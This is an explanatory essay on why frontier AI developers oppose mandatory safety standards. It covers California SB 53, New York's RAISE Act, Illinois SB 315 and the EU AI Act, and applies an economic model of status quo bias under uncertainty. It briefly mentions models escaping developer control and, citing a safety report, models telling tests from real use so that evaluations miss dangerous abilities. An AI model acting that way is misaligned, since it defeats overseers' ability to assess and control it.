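# Why AI developers oppose mandatory safety standards before they know who will bear the cost

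## What the proposed standards require and how companies take sides

A mandatory safety standard for advanced AI is a legal duty on the companies that train the most capable models, with penalties for breach. Lawmakers call these companies frontier developers, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A standard can require a company to test a model, publish information about its risks, let an outside auditor check the company's practices, or withhold the model from release. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have adopted such standards since 2024, and members of the US Congress have introduced a federal one.

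The leaders of these companies often ask for regulation, but the companies or their trade associations often oppose particular bills. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on June 2, 2026, and Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met congressional leaders that week. Nine months earlier, California's legislature had been about to pass SB 53, which mostly required developers to publish their own safety plans. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed more than fifty supporters in its analysis, *SB 53* (2025), and Anthropic was the only major frontier developer among them. OpenAI, Google and Meta had registered no position. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it.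 They wrote, "We share your goal of ensuring the safe and responsible development of AI", before setting out their objections at length.

A company can sincerely want a rule and still dislike the one proposed, though bad faith may sometimes be the explanation. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Washington think tank CSIS found that governments disagree on key definitions and scope even where they agree on the outline, and that such details have often held up legislation. A company can also want a rule but not know whether the proposed version will cost it more than it costs its competitors. This motive is harder for outsiders to detect because companies are unlikely to state it in letters to legislators.

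### Disclosure, audits and stopping a release

Disclosure duties are the most common requirement. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the enacted law, requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they look for catastrophic risks in their models and what they do about them. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, for instance because a model helped someone build a biological weapon or escaped its developer's control. Developers must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. They can decide how cautious their framework should be, but they break the law if they fail to publish it or follow it.

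A company that already does these things can estimate the cost fairly well. In its letter of support to the California committee, Anthropic said the bill would formalize practices that it and many other developers already followed. But a company with a strict framework has more commitments to breach than a company with a vague one, so the law rewards vagueness.

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of large AI developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, the fee cannot depend on the result, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving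 it.

The proposals differ in what the auditor checks. In Illinois, the auditor checks whether the company complies with the act, which largely means whether it has followed its own framework. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, would go further for the biggest companies. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, explains that "large" developers would need only a certificate that they follow their framework, while a licensed auditor would judge whether the safety practices of "very large" developers are adequate. A company can prepare for a compliance check by keeping good records, but it can be much less sure how an outside auditor will judge its safety practices.

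A duty to stop a release is the heaviest requirement, and none of the three state laws now contains one, though New York's legislature passed one in 2025. The *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, would have barred a large developer from deploying a model if this "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could have sought a court order and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Developers would have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant without knowing whether the attorney general would agree.

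Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The replacement text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, omits the ban on risky releases and cuts the maximum fines by 90%.

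The European Commission, as regulator, can request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to its document *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Commission officials say they prefer to try talks with the company first.

### The rules as they stand in December 2026

The three state laws share most of their wording. All cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place the fuller duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), argues that together the laws amount to a national standard in practice, because developers will operate their models in those states anyway. California's law has applied since January 1, 2026 (Center Forward, 2026), and the other two start a year later.

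The EU's AI Act reaches more companies. It covers every provider of a general-purpose AI model, which can perform many different tasks, and adds duties for the most advanced models. The European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that its AI Office could enforce these rules from August 2, 2026. The duties had already applied for a year.

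| Rule | Who must comply | Main duty | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; fuller duties above $500 million revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on each new model; report incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | As in California | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | January 1, 2027 |
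| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | All providers; extra duties for the most advanced models | Document the model and summarize its training content; for the most advanced, assess and reduce large-scale risks | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
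| US federal law | No statute | None | None | None |

The state fines are small for companies of this size. For a company at the $500 million threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The EU fine grows with the company's turnover (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). At $50 billion in turnover, 3% comes to $1.5 billion, or 500 times the Illinois maximum for a repeat violation. The associations that opposed SB 53 complained that a company might be fined $1 million for a paperwork error, but frontier developers probably worry more about staff time, disclosures that competitors can read and the risk of a delayed release than about the state fines.

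Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a year of federal attempts to override state AI laws through an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Their text would have barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting, which lawyers call preemption. In November Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws remain in force. Crowell & Moring write in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that members of both parties support bills of this general kind, but that divided government leaves their scope and timing uncertain.

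The federal government has intervened even without an AI safety statute. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's model Fable over a security vulnerability. LawAI, a legal research institute, criticized the department for improvising with powers that Congress never designed for frontier AI. A developer that defeats a bill may therefore still face regulation that it had no chance to negotiate.

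### How a company acts on a bill

The most formal way for a company or association to influence legislators is to register a position with the committee considering a bill. The committee's staff print the position in their analysis. The usual choices are "support", "oppose", "support if amended" and "oppose unless amended".

"Oppose unless amended" is in effect an offer to bargain, and SB 53's backers conceded a good deal. According to the committee's analysts, amendments made to address opponents' concerns removed the independent audits due to start in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

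Registered positions are good evidence because they are public and tied to a particular version of a bill, but they are imprecise. The same analysts warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, because the latest amendments had gone into print only the week before. All nine organizations on the two opposing lists were business associations, so the lists don't show which frontier developers, if any, wanted the bill to fail.

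The two sides' letters show that both cared a good deal about which competitors the bill would bind. The three associations objected that it would exempt small companies with powerful models, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as their example. They also wanted 60 days to correct violations, a more flexible deadline for incident reports and stronger protection for trade secrets. Anthropic praised the exemption for smaller companies. It argued that without the bill, developers could face growing incentives to cut back their safety programs to compete, whereas a common rule would create a level playing field.

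A company can also oppose a bill through a trade association, without signing anything itself. CCIA (2025), for example, opposed the RAISE Act and called for a veto. In 2026 it opposed a broad Connecticut AI bill at a committee hearing in March and wrote to the governor in May asking for a veto (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The governor signed the bill. Matt Schruers, who leads CCIA, does not oppose all rules, and at a panel he argued for a single national standard that companies could follow in all 50 states (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

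Campaign spending can influence policy earlier, by affecting who gets elected. Built In reports that several prominent companies have formed AI super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

Companies also talk to officials directly, as Altman did in Washington. Governors matter as much as legislators in these talks because they can veto a bill, as Gavin Newsom did in 2024 with SB 1047, the stricter predecessor of SB 53, or demand changes before signing, as Hochul did. In the EU, where the law is already in place, the AI Office has been discussing compliance with developers since August 2025.

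### Who votes, and when

The word "vote" has two meanings in this subject. Suppose a town council proposes to close a shopping street to cars. The shopkeepers' association votes on whether to oppose the plan, and later the council votes on the plan itself. The shopkeepers control the association's decision but can only try to influence the council's.

Frontier developers can also vote, or agree on a position less formally, inside a trade association or another industry body. But only elected members vote in a legislature, as when the California Senate voted 37–0 for SB 53. A theory of how firms would vote on a standard therefore applies directly to an industry body, and to a legislature only to the extent that legislators listen to industry.

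Before the closure, the shopkeepers know that some shops will gain from people on foot and others will lose customers who come by car, but most cannot tell which group they will fall into. Economists call this the *ex ante* position. A year after the closure, each shop's takings show whether it gained or lost, and this is the *ex post* position. If the owners sign a joint petition before the closure, they form a *common front*, a coalition that opposes a measure before its members know which of them it would burden.

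The owner of the furniture shop, by contrast, knows the closure will hurt her because all her customers come by van, and she signs for that reason. Her signature looks the same as everyone else's. Similarly, a list of the companies against an AI bill doesn't show which of them know that the bill will hurt them.

Unlike the street, which closes on a particular day, an AI law can leave developers unsure who will bear its cost long after the legislature has voted. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, but the audit duty does not begin until 2028. New York's new oversight office may add reporting requirements by regulation. California's law directs a state department to consider each year how well a company can determine, before training a model, whether the law will cover it. By May 2026, the EU's incident-reporting duty had been law for nine months. Doubt about its scope may be part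 of the reason that OpenAI did not report an incident that month, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

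## What a developer could gain or lose, and what it cannot know in advance

A developer can list most of what a safety bill might do to it, because supporters and opponents of past bills have already described these effects. Estimating their size is much harder. Some are small and fairly predictable, such as the hours staff will spend on reports. The largest, such as a blocked release, may affect one company but not its competitors, and often no company can predict which one.

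### What a standard offers

A standard can relieve the pressure to cut corners, the gain that Anthropic stressed in its letter on SB 53. Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, promised that "no company has an economic incentive to cut corners or abandon its safety plan" (quoted in Rinehart, *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, 2025). Some companies have written this pressure into their own policies. According to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), Meta and OpenAI define acceptable risk relative to what their competitors have released. Proof that a competitor was keeping its safeguards would make it easier for Meta and OpenAI to keep theirs.

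Developers also share a reputation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) compares the danger to Three Mile Island, the 1979 reactor accident that damaged the whole nuclear industry. An AI accident on that scale would hurt every developer, but each has reason to count only its own losses when deciding how much to spend on prevention. A careful company probably gains most from a common rule, since it already spends money on precautions and would also benefit from those its competitors had to take. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and wants an insurance mandate, but the argument applies to any rule that makes careless firms more careful.

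The last gain is legal clarity. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty, whereas uncertain liability paralyzes companies. A bill can offer clarity in return for compliance. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill from SB 315, a developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not be liable for critical harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. SB 315 offers less clarity. The Consumer Technology Association (2026), or CTA, complained to the bill's sponsor that it had no clear safe harbor and left open who would be liable after a user modified a model.

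### What it could cost

Published estimates of the routine costs are rough, and the three below all concern drafts or proposals, not the current state laws. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the strictest text then under negotiation in Brussels. The organization wanted strict rules, but it chose assumptions that would push the estimate up, such as San Francisco salaries. Rinehart's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025) discusses a federal reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden. In the article on New York, Rinehart asked several language models to read the RAISE Act and estimate the work involved.

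| Estimate | What it covers | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Future Society | Testing, outside evaluation and paperwork for one model | Salaries, expert interviews and costs in other regulated industries | About €0.8 million for a model trained with 10²⁴ operations (1.34% of the investment in it); about €1.4 million at 10²⁶ (0.07%). Outside evaluation makes up about €0.1 million and €0.4 million of these |
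| US Commerce Department, in Rinehart | Quarterly reports on advanced models and computing clusters | Agency estimate | 5,000 hours a year in total, or 333 per company if 15 companies report |
| Rinehart | The RAISE Act as first proposed | Answers from language models | 1,070–2,810 hours in the first year, then 280–1,600 a year |

These are small sums for a frontier developer. California's official assessors valued a lawyer's time at $100.61 an hour when estimating the cost of a different set of rules, and at that rate even 2,810 hours comes to about $283,000. Industry groups dispute such figures. The US Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and CCIA all told the Commerce Department that 5,000 hours was far too low, and one executive put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 per company a year. The groups may be right, since Congress's auditors have found official paperwork estimates both too high and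 too low. But even if every figure in the table is ten times too low, a company that spends billions on a model can pay it. A smaller developer might struggle, because part of the cost of a review doesn't depend on the company's size.

The heavier losses, such as those from delay, don't appear in the table. If a company takes in $50 billion a year and a new model would add a tenth to that, each week of delay holds back about $96 million in sales, far more than any cost in the table.

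Losses from liability and exposed secrets are harder to estimate. *Third-party compliance reviews* warns that a review can help a plaintiff prove negligence by showing that a company knew of a danger and did too little about it. Reviewers may also see security systems, release schedules and details of how a company trains its models. The same paper cites a count of 247 security incidents that outside contractors and suppliers caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an Amazon Web Services insider noticed a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to reach banking data at Capital One. Reviewers also find weaknesses and help fix them, so reviews could still improve security overall.

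A blocked release is probably the worst outcome for a developer, which could lose most of the return on a model it has already paid for. The RAISE Act could have caused this by banning risky deployments, but Governor Hochul and the legislature agreed to drop the ban. DLA Piper (2025) pointed out at the time that a duty to adopt "appropriate" safeguards might survive, and that nobody could yet say what "appropriate" meant.

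### What a developer cannot predict

A growing company can't be sure when it will cross a regulatory threshold. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains that California counts the previous year's revenue and includes a developer's affiliates, so a start-up bought by a large company could take on the fuller duties almost at once. The state's technology department must also recommend updates to the law every year. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a fixed threshold will catch more firms, including smaller ones, as computing gets cheaper. A company also can't be sure that its competitors will be covered, because thresholds can miss the firms they are meant for. Ball notes that several would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from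 extra training after the main run.

The tests are also unsettled. Under SB 315, auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Opposition Testimony*, Bos (2026) objected on behalf of the trade association NetChoice that no such standards exist for frontier models. Supporters of audits largely agree, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also finds no universally accepted criteria. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a test can miss a dangerous ability. The lack of accepted methods affects every developer today, but whoever eventually chooses the methods will probably choose ones closer to some companies' existing practice than to others'.

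Auditors will then have to use their judgment. Ninia Linero of TechNet told an Illinois committee that the bill would require private actors to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification, as Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. A week earlier, the state senate's Republican leader complained that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbor from serving as an auditor. According to *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (WTTW News, 2026), legislators responded with amendments on who may audit and what an audit should include.

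The best reply to Linero is that the auditors check each company against its own framework, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) stresses. This narrows the auditor's discretion but doesn't remove it, because the frameworks can be vague. OpenAI described the risk thresholds in its first framework as "speculative". Two auditors could read the same sentence and reach opposite verdicts. An auditor could also err in the company's favor, since it has a reason to keep a large client happy.

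A company that supports New York's RAISE Act is also accepting rules that nobody has drafted yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that New York lets regulators write rules directly, whereas California's officials can only recommend changes to the legislature. New York has put its new AI oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, according to National Law Review.

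A company also doesn't know who will enforce the law. In Illinois, the attorney general brings the cases, and voters may have elected a different one by the time a company breaks a rule. Ball argues that developers will share sensitive information only if they trust that neither an aggressive regulator nor another agency that obtains it will use it against them. The federal export controls on Anthropic's Fable model, which singled out one developer, suggest that this fear is reasonable.

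Finally, no one knows which company will be ahead when a rule takes effect. California's SB 1047 would have set maximum fines at 10% of the cost of a model's computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The company with the largest training run would have faced the largest potential fine. The effect of a ban on dangerous models depends even more on who is ahead, since it binds whoever builds such a model first. In 2026 that might have been Anthropic, which said its Mythos model was too powerful a cyberweapon to release to the public. A lead can shrink quickly. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. The Illinois act's audits will start eighteen months after its signing, and the lead could change in that time.

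### Objections that don't depend on who pays

Opponents have several arguments that would still stand if every developer knew exactly what a bill would cost it.

One objection to mandatory standards is that the science is too immature. If nobody can test reliably for dangerous abilities, a law that requires tests may create false comfort and take up the time of people who could be inventing better ones. Bengio and colleagues partly agree. They warn that governments that act too early can entrench measures that don't work, but also that waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed. Rinehart adds that companies increasingly rely on safeguards outside the model, such as content filters and live monitoring, so a law that focuses on the model may regulate the wrong thing.

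Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, answer by separating two kinds of rule. A "substantive" rule limits what a developer may do with a model, and the researchers accept that weak science can justify postponing it. A "process" rule governs how a developer works, for instance by making it document risks or hire an outside assessor. The researchers argue that weak science is a reason to adopt process rules soon, because such rules produce the missing evidence. Their argument is convincing for disclosure, but less so for a yearly audit backed by fines of up to $3 million, if Bos is right that nobody qualified can perform one, and it doesn't defend a ban on releases at all. They also concede that the information might lead to stricter rules later, though only if policymakers find it persuasive, and that condition may not reassure a developer.

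Open-weight developers publish their trained models so that anyone can download, run and change them. In its campaign against the RAISE Act, the AI Alliance argued that these developers can't foresee or prevent every misuse, yet would be held responsible for it under a subjective test of "unreasonable risk". Users can often remove a published model's safeguards with very little computing power. The safest way to comply might be to stop publishing models, which would deprive researchers and smaller companies of them.

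New York met much of this objection by removing the ban on risky releases. An open-weight developer can write a safety framework and a risk report as well as any other developer. But its lack of control over a model after release is also a reason to check the model beforehand, since nobody can recall one that thousands of people have downloaded.

Developers also fear having to satisfy fifty different laws, and Levi and colleagues describe the Illinois act as part of an "emerging patchwork". For example, New York's deadline for reporting an incident is much shorter than California's. But Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three state laws "substantially harmonized". OpenAI preferred a federal law, but its representative told Illinois senators that aligned state laws could help create a national direction. A company can follow the strictest version everywhere as long as the laws differ only in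 degree, but this would fail if one state required something that another prohibited.

Another risk is capture, in which regulated companies come to shape a rule for their own benefit. Ball explains that this can happen without corruption, because the regulator defers to companies that understand the technology better than it does. Large companies can also absorb fixed costs that would put a small competitor out of business. The $500 million threshold partly addresses this by sparing small firms the heaviest duties. Ball, who opposes a central regulator, admits that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades.

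Ball also worries that lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies could press a single AI regulator to hold back products that compete with them. Ball instead proposes that the government license several private bodies to certify developers that volunteer. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their products.

The most serious objection is to shutdown powers. An official who can stop a release can also use that power to punish a company for its politics or extract favors from it, and even a short stoppage could cost the company more than any fine in the state laws. Legislators have become more cautious about such powers. National Law Review notes that the RAISE Act, unlike SB 1047, never required developers to build a "kill switch" into their models. Supporters of a statute can also reply that governments already have such powers, since the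 Commerce Department did not need an AI safety law to act against Fable. A statute could at least set out the grounds for an order and let a judge review it, as the original RAISE Act did by having the attorney general go to court. But a judge needs a workable test, and Bos raised a fair question about the word "unreasonable" in the Illinois bill by asking whether a 0.1% chance of catastrophe is reasonable, or a 0.01% chance.

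### Telling the reasons apart

A company that calls a bill "too uncertain" could mean several things. It may not know whether the bill will hurt it more than its competitors, which is the firm-specific uncertainty described above. It may doubt that audits prevent accidents at all, a doubt that all developers share. It may know what the bill will cost and cite uncertainty to avoid discussing that. Or it may be trying to delay the bill. Companies' letters look much the same in each case, so their actions once the costs become clear are better evidence of what they meant.

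| Reason for opposing | What should happen once the costs are clear |
|---|---|
| Firm-specific uncertainty | Opponents split: those that turn out to gain accept the rule, and those that lose keep fighting it |
| Doubt that the standard works | Developers move together, in whichever direction the results point |
| A cost the company already knew | Nothing changes unless an amendment removes that cost |
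| Uncertainty as a tactic | The company finds a new reason to wait |

Illinois hasn't reached that stage, but opponents' requests there are informative. NetChoice's *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Veto Request* (2026) asked the governor to veto the bill or at least strike the audit clause. Bos had earlier suggested that the state study whether qualified auditors exist before requiring audits. These requests are specific, and a study could have settled the doubt about auditors, which counts in favor of NetChoice's sincerity. They don't show whether NetChoice's members shared that doubt, because its testimony included a disclaimer that it did not necessarily represent their views. TechNet's behavior is harder to interpret. It repeated its complaint about auditors in the same week that legislators amended the bill to address the problem, but the amendments could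 not supply the national standards that TechNet said were missing.

Bos also warned that the burden would fall hardest on start-ups, although the audit duty applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The warning makes sense if one expects today's start-ups to grow past that threshold or the threshold to fall. Otherwise, it seems to have been added only to pad the argument.

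Dougherty reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, even though they were certain to face the audits and could not know how the auditors would judge them. Their support is the strongest evidence that uncertainty alone does not explain why developers oppose mandatory standards. The two companies may have thought the gains were worth the risk, or expected to pass easily.

Many critics of the industry think the profit motive is enough to explain why companies oppose safety standards. Frontier developers depend on investors and computing suppliers who have spent enormous sums and expect a return, so developers resist anything that might slow them down and try to weaken the rules they can't stop. Abiri writes, "Tech companies prefer freedom to accountability." On this view, a developer opposes a bill because it expects to lose money, whether or not its competitors would lose more.

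The simplest version of the profit explanation can't account for two leading developers backing the Illinois bill. A more careful version can, because a company may support a rule that mostly requires what it already does, especially if the alternative is worse. CSIS found that state bills that mirror industry practice have become law, while the most demanding ones have failed. But this pattern fits the uncertainty explanation equally well, because a company can predict the cost of a familiar practice better than that of an unfamiliar one. A better test would compare an expensive but predictable rule, such as a large fixed fee, with one that is cheap on average but could badly hurt a few firms. If companies care only about profit, they should oppose the fee more strongly.

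Casper and colleagues describe how companies facing rules on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change used uncertainty to delay action by calling for more evidence. They set a doctor's 1965 testimony on smoking beside a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed SB 1047, and invite readers to guess which is which. They also found that five of the seventeen people who wrote a prominent article calling for "evidence-based" AI policy had industry ties that the article did not disclose.

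Similar wording doesn't prove similar motives, and Casper and colleagues warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence as a single group. Testimony from insiders is better evidence of motive. S. J. Green, once head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

Outsiders can still check whether a company has said what evidence would satisfy it. In May 2026, CTA urged Illinois to wait until California and New York had implemented their laws and policymakers had evaluated the results, but it did not say which results would change its mind. California's law had been in effect for less than five months, and New York's would start on the same day as the Illinois act, so Illinois would have had to wait until 2028 for a full year of results from both states.

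## Why a majority can reject a standard it would later support

A group can vote down a rule that most of its members would be glad to have, even if every member reasons correctly. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) shows that this can happen when some people can't tell beforehand whether they will gain or lose. Fernandez and Rodrik wanted to explain why governments so often avoid policies that economists recommend, and their main example was free trade. Their result doesn't depend on the usual explanation, which was that the people who benefit from the old policy have more political power because, say, a few protected manufacturers can organize more easily than millions of shoppers.

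They also wanted to explain why business had opposed trade liberalization but later became its staunchest defender. Authoritarian governments imposed these reforms in Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, in Chile in the 1970s and in Turkey in the 1980s.

### How the vote fails

In Fernandez and Rodrik's example, 40% of voters are sure to gain 0.2 each from a reform (the units don't matter). Of the other 60%, a third will gain 0.2 each and two thirds will lose 0.2 each. Everyone knows these proportions, but none of the 60% know which group they will be in. The reform is worth having overall because 60% of voters gain and 40% lose, for an average gain of 0.04 per voter.

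An uncertain voter works out what to expect:

(1/3 × 0.2) − (2/3 × 0.2) = −0.067

The uncertain voters have a reason to vote no, and they are a majority, so the reform fails by 60% to 40%. If the same people voted after learning how the reform would affect them, it would pass by 60% to 40%.

These voters can reject the standard without being timid or confused. Fernandez and Rodrik assume that they care only about the average outcome and not about risk, and more cautious voters would be even harder to win over. Knowing that most people would be pleased afterwards doesn't change the vote, because each uncertain voter will still probably lose. Economists call the result a status quo bias, which here describes the group's decision, not a psychological failing in its members.

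The same thing could happen in a trade association of five developers. The numbers here are invented. An audit standard would be worth 3 each to A and B, which already pay for outside audits and want their competitors to do the same. C, D and E have never hired an auditor. One of them will also gain 3, because its records happen to suit the auditors' methods. The other two will have to rebuild their systems and will lose 2 each.

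| Developer | Expects beforehand | Vote beforehand | Actual result | Vote afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | For | +3 | For |
| B | +3 | For | +3 | For |
| C | −1/3 | Against | +3 | For |
| D | −1/3 | Against | −2 | Against |
| E | −1/3 | Against | −2 | Against |
| Total | +5 | 3–2 against | +5 | 3–2 in favor |

The association gives up a total gain of 5 by rejecting the standard. If a legislature had imposed it, the association would have voted to keep it, because C would have changed sides.

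To state the condition generally, let *w* be the share of members who are sure to gain, *q* an uncertain member's chance of gaining, *g* the size of each gain and *l* the size of each loss. Suppose that the sure gainers are a minority, so *w* is below one half. A majority will then reject the standard beforehand and support it afterwards if two things are true:

- *q* × *g* < (1 − *q*) × *l*, so an uncertain member expects to lose;
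- *w* + (1 − *w*) × *q* > 1/2, so more than half of all members gain in the end.

Rearranging the first line gives *q* < *l* / (*g* + *l*). The right-hand side is the break-even chance, the chance of gaining at which an uncertain member would be indifferent. For the five developers it is 2 / (3 + 2), or 40%, and C, D and E each had a 33% chance. If two of the three had stood to gain, each would have had a 67% chance, and all five developers would have voted for the standard.

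The break-even chance is also the share of members who must gain for the standard to benefit the group as a whole. Here 60% of members gained, and the break-even chance was 40%. The group therefore rejects a worthwhile standard when the uncertain members' odds of gaining are below the break-even chance but the overall share of gainers is above it.

In this simple version, uncertainty can defeat a standard with a net benefit to the industry only if some developers already know they will gain from it. When C votes, it ignores what A and B stand to gain. If nobody were sure of gaining, every developer would expect an equal share of the net benefit, and all would vote for the standard.

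Anthropic was the only major frontier developer to back SB 53, and it may have been a sure gainer of this kind. But it would also have been the only supporter if all the others had known that the bill would hurt them.

The example takes the voters' ignorance for granted, so Fernandez and Rodrik also built a fuller model to explain it. Workers in a protected industry vote on whether to cut a tariff. The cut would raise wages in the export industry, but a worker who wants to move there must pay for training before she finds out how much the move will cost her. At a certain size of tariff cut, workers expect to do equally well whether they train or stay put. Those who stay put lose, because the exported good has become more expensive and their wages haven't risen. Since training is worth no more than that on average, all the protected workers expect to lose and vote against the cut, including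 some who would have moved at low cost and come out ahead.

A developer facing its first audit may be in a similar position. It has to build and pay for a compliance system before it can learn how well its models and records will do in the audit.

### Why the bias favors existing policy

Uncertainty can also lead a group to adopt a rule that most members later regret. In Fernandez and Rodrik's second example, 10% of voters know they will gain 0.3 each. The other 90% don't know whether they will be among the 20% of voters who also gain 0.3 each or the 70% who lose 0.067 each. An uncertain voter expects to gain about 0.015, so everybody votes yes. A year later, the 70% who lost want the old policy back.

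If people vote only once, uncertainty can push the result either way, so there is no general bias against reform. Fernandez and Rodrik get the bias by adding a second vote. Members of a group find out who has lost only if the group adopts the reform, and a majority of losers can then repeal it. If the group rejects the reform, the uncertain 60% in the first example are just as uncertain a year later, so they vote no again. Existing policy therefore wins in both examples, even though the reform would have raised the total.

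The prospect of repeal can stop a reform from passing. If workers expect a tariff cut to last only a year, they may not earn back the cost of training, so they may oppose it even if they would have supported a permanent cut. Similarly, a developer that expects Congress to override a state's audit law has less to gain from building a compliance system for that state, so it has less reason to support the law.

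The assumption that a group learns nothing if it rejects a standard is doubtful for AI, because several governments regulate the same few companies. If Illinois had rejected SB 315, developers could still have learned from California how officials treat safety frameworks and incident reports. They would have learned less about yearly audits, which California doesn't require.

Ciccone's 2004 comment, which reuses the original article's title, *Resistance to Reform*, attacked the two-vote argument more directly. The argument holds only if people who would have opposed a reform with full knowledge also vote to repeal it once they have that knowledge. But a worker who would have voted no because moving is expensive may move anyway once the reform is in place. By the second vote she has already paid for the move and works in the industry that benefits, so she votes to keep the reform. Ciccone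 proved that in Fernandez and Rodrik's own model, uncertainty can produce a permanent reform that a fully informed majority would have rejected.

Developers might adapt in the same way. Suppose a standard would cost a developer 5 to prepare for and then bring in 1 a year for four years, perhaps because customers trust audited models. With full information, the developer would vote no, since it would lose 1 overall. But once it has spent the 5, repeal would only take away the yearly gain, so it would vote to keep the standard.

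Whether a majority would later support a standard it now opposes depends on when developers bear the costs. When Ciccone changed the model so that workers could move for free, the bias against reform came back. Compliance software and staff training are mostly one-time costs, so a developer that has paid them has little to gain from repeal. Audit fees and delayed releases recur every year, and repeal would end them. Ciccone's argument is therefore stronger for a duty to publish a safety framework than for a duty to pass an audit before each release.

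Adaptation also makes the history of trade reform harder to interpret. Korean and Turkish businesses may have come to defend free trade because they discovered that they had stood to gain from the start, as Fernandez and Rodrik suggest. They may also have rebuilt themselves around exports and come to depend on free trade. Some of the firms that the reforms ruined had presumably closed by then and could no longer object.

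Ciccone also points out that uncertainty can block bad reforms. Take five developers again, and suppose that under a standard three of them would gain 1 each and the other two would lose 4 each, for a total loss of 5. If they all knew their own results, the standard would pass by 3 to 2. If none of them knew, each would expect to lose 1, and they would reject it unanimously. Uncertainty would have protected two developers from losing far more than the others gained. So developers who reject a standard because they don't know how they will fare aren't necessarily rejecting a good one.

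### Why the winners can't simply promise to pay

If a standard produces a total gain of 5, the winners should be able to compensate the losers and still gain. In the association from the table, A, B and C could each pay 4/3 into a fund that covered D's and E's losses. The winners would keep 5/3 each, and D and E would break even. Before knowing who would win or lose, all five would have reason to vote for the standard and the fund together.

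However, the payments fall due after the vote. By then A, B and C know that they have won, and they can use their majority to keep the standard and cancel the fund. C, D and E can foresee this when they first vote. Two of them will depend on the goodwill of the other three members, but none of them knows which two. Fernandez and Rodrik raise this problem briefly and leave it open, because the answer depends on exactly how the members bargain.

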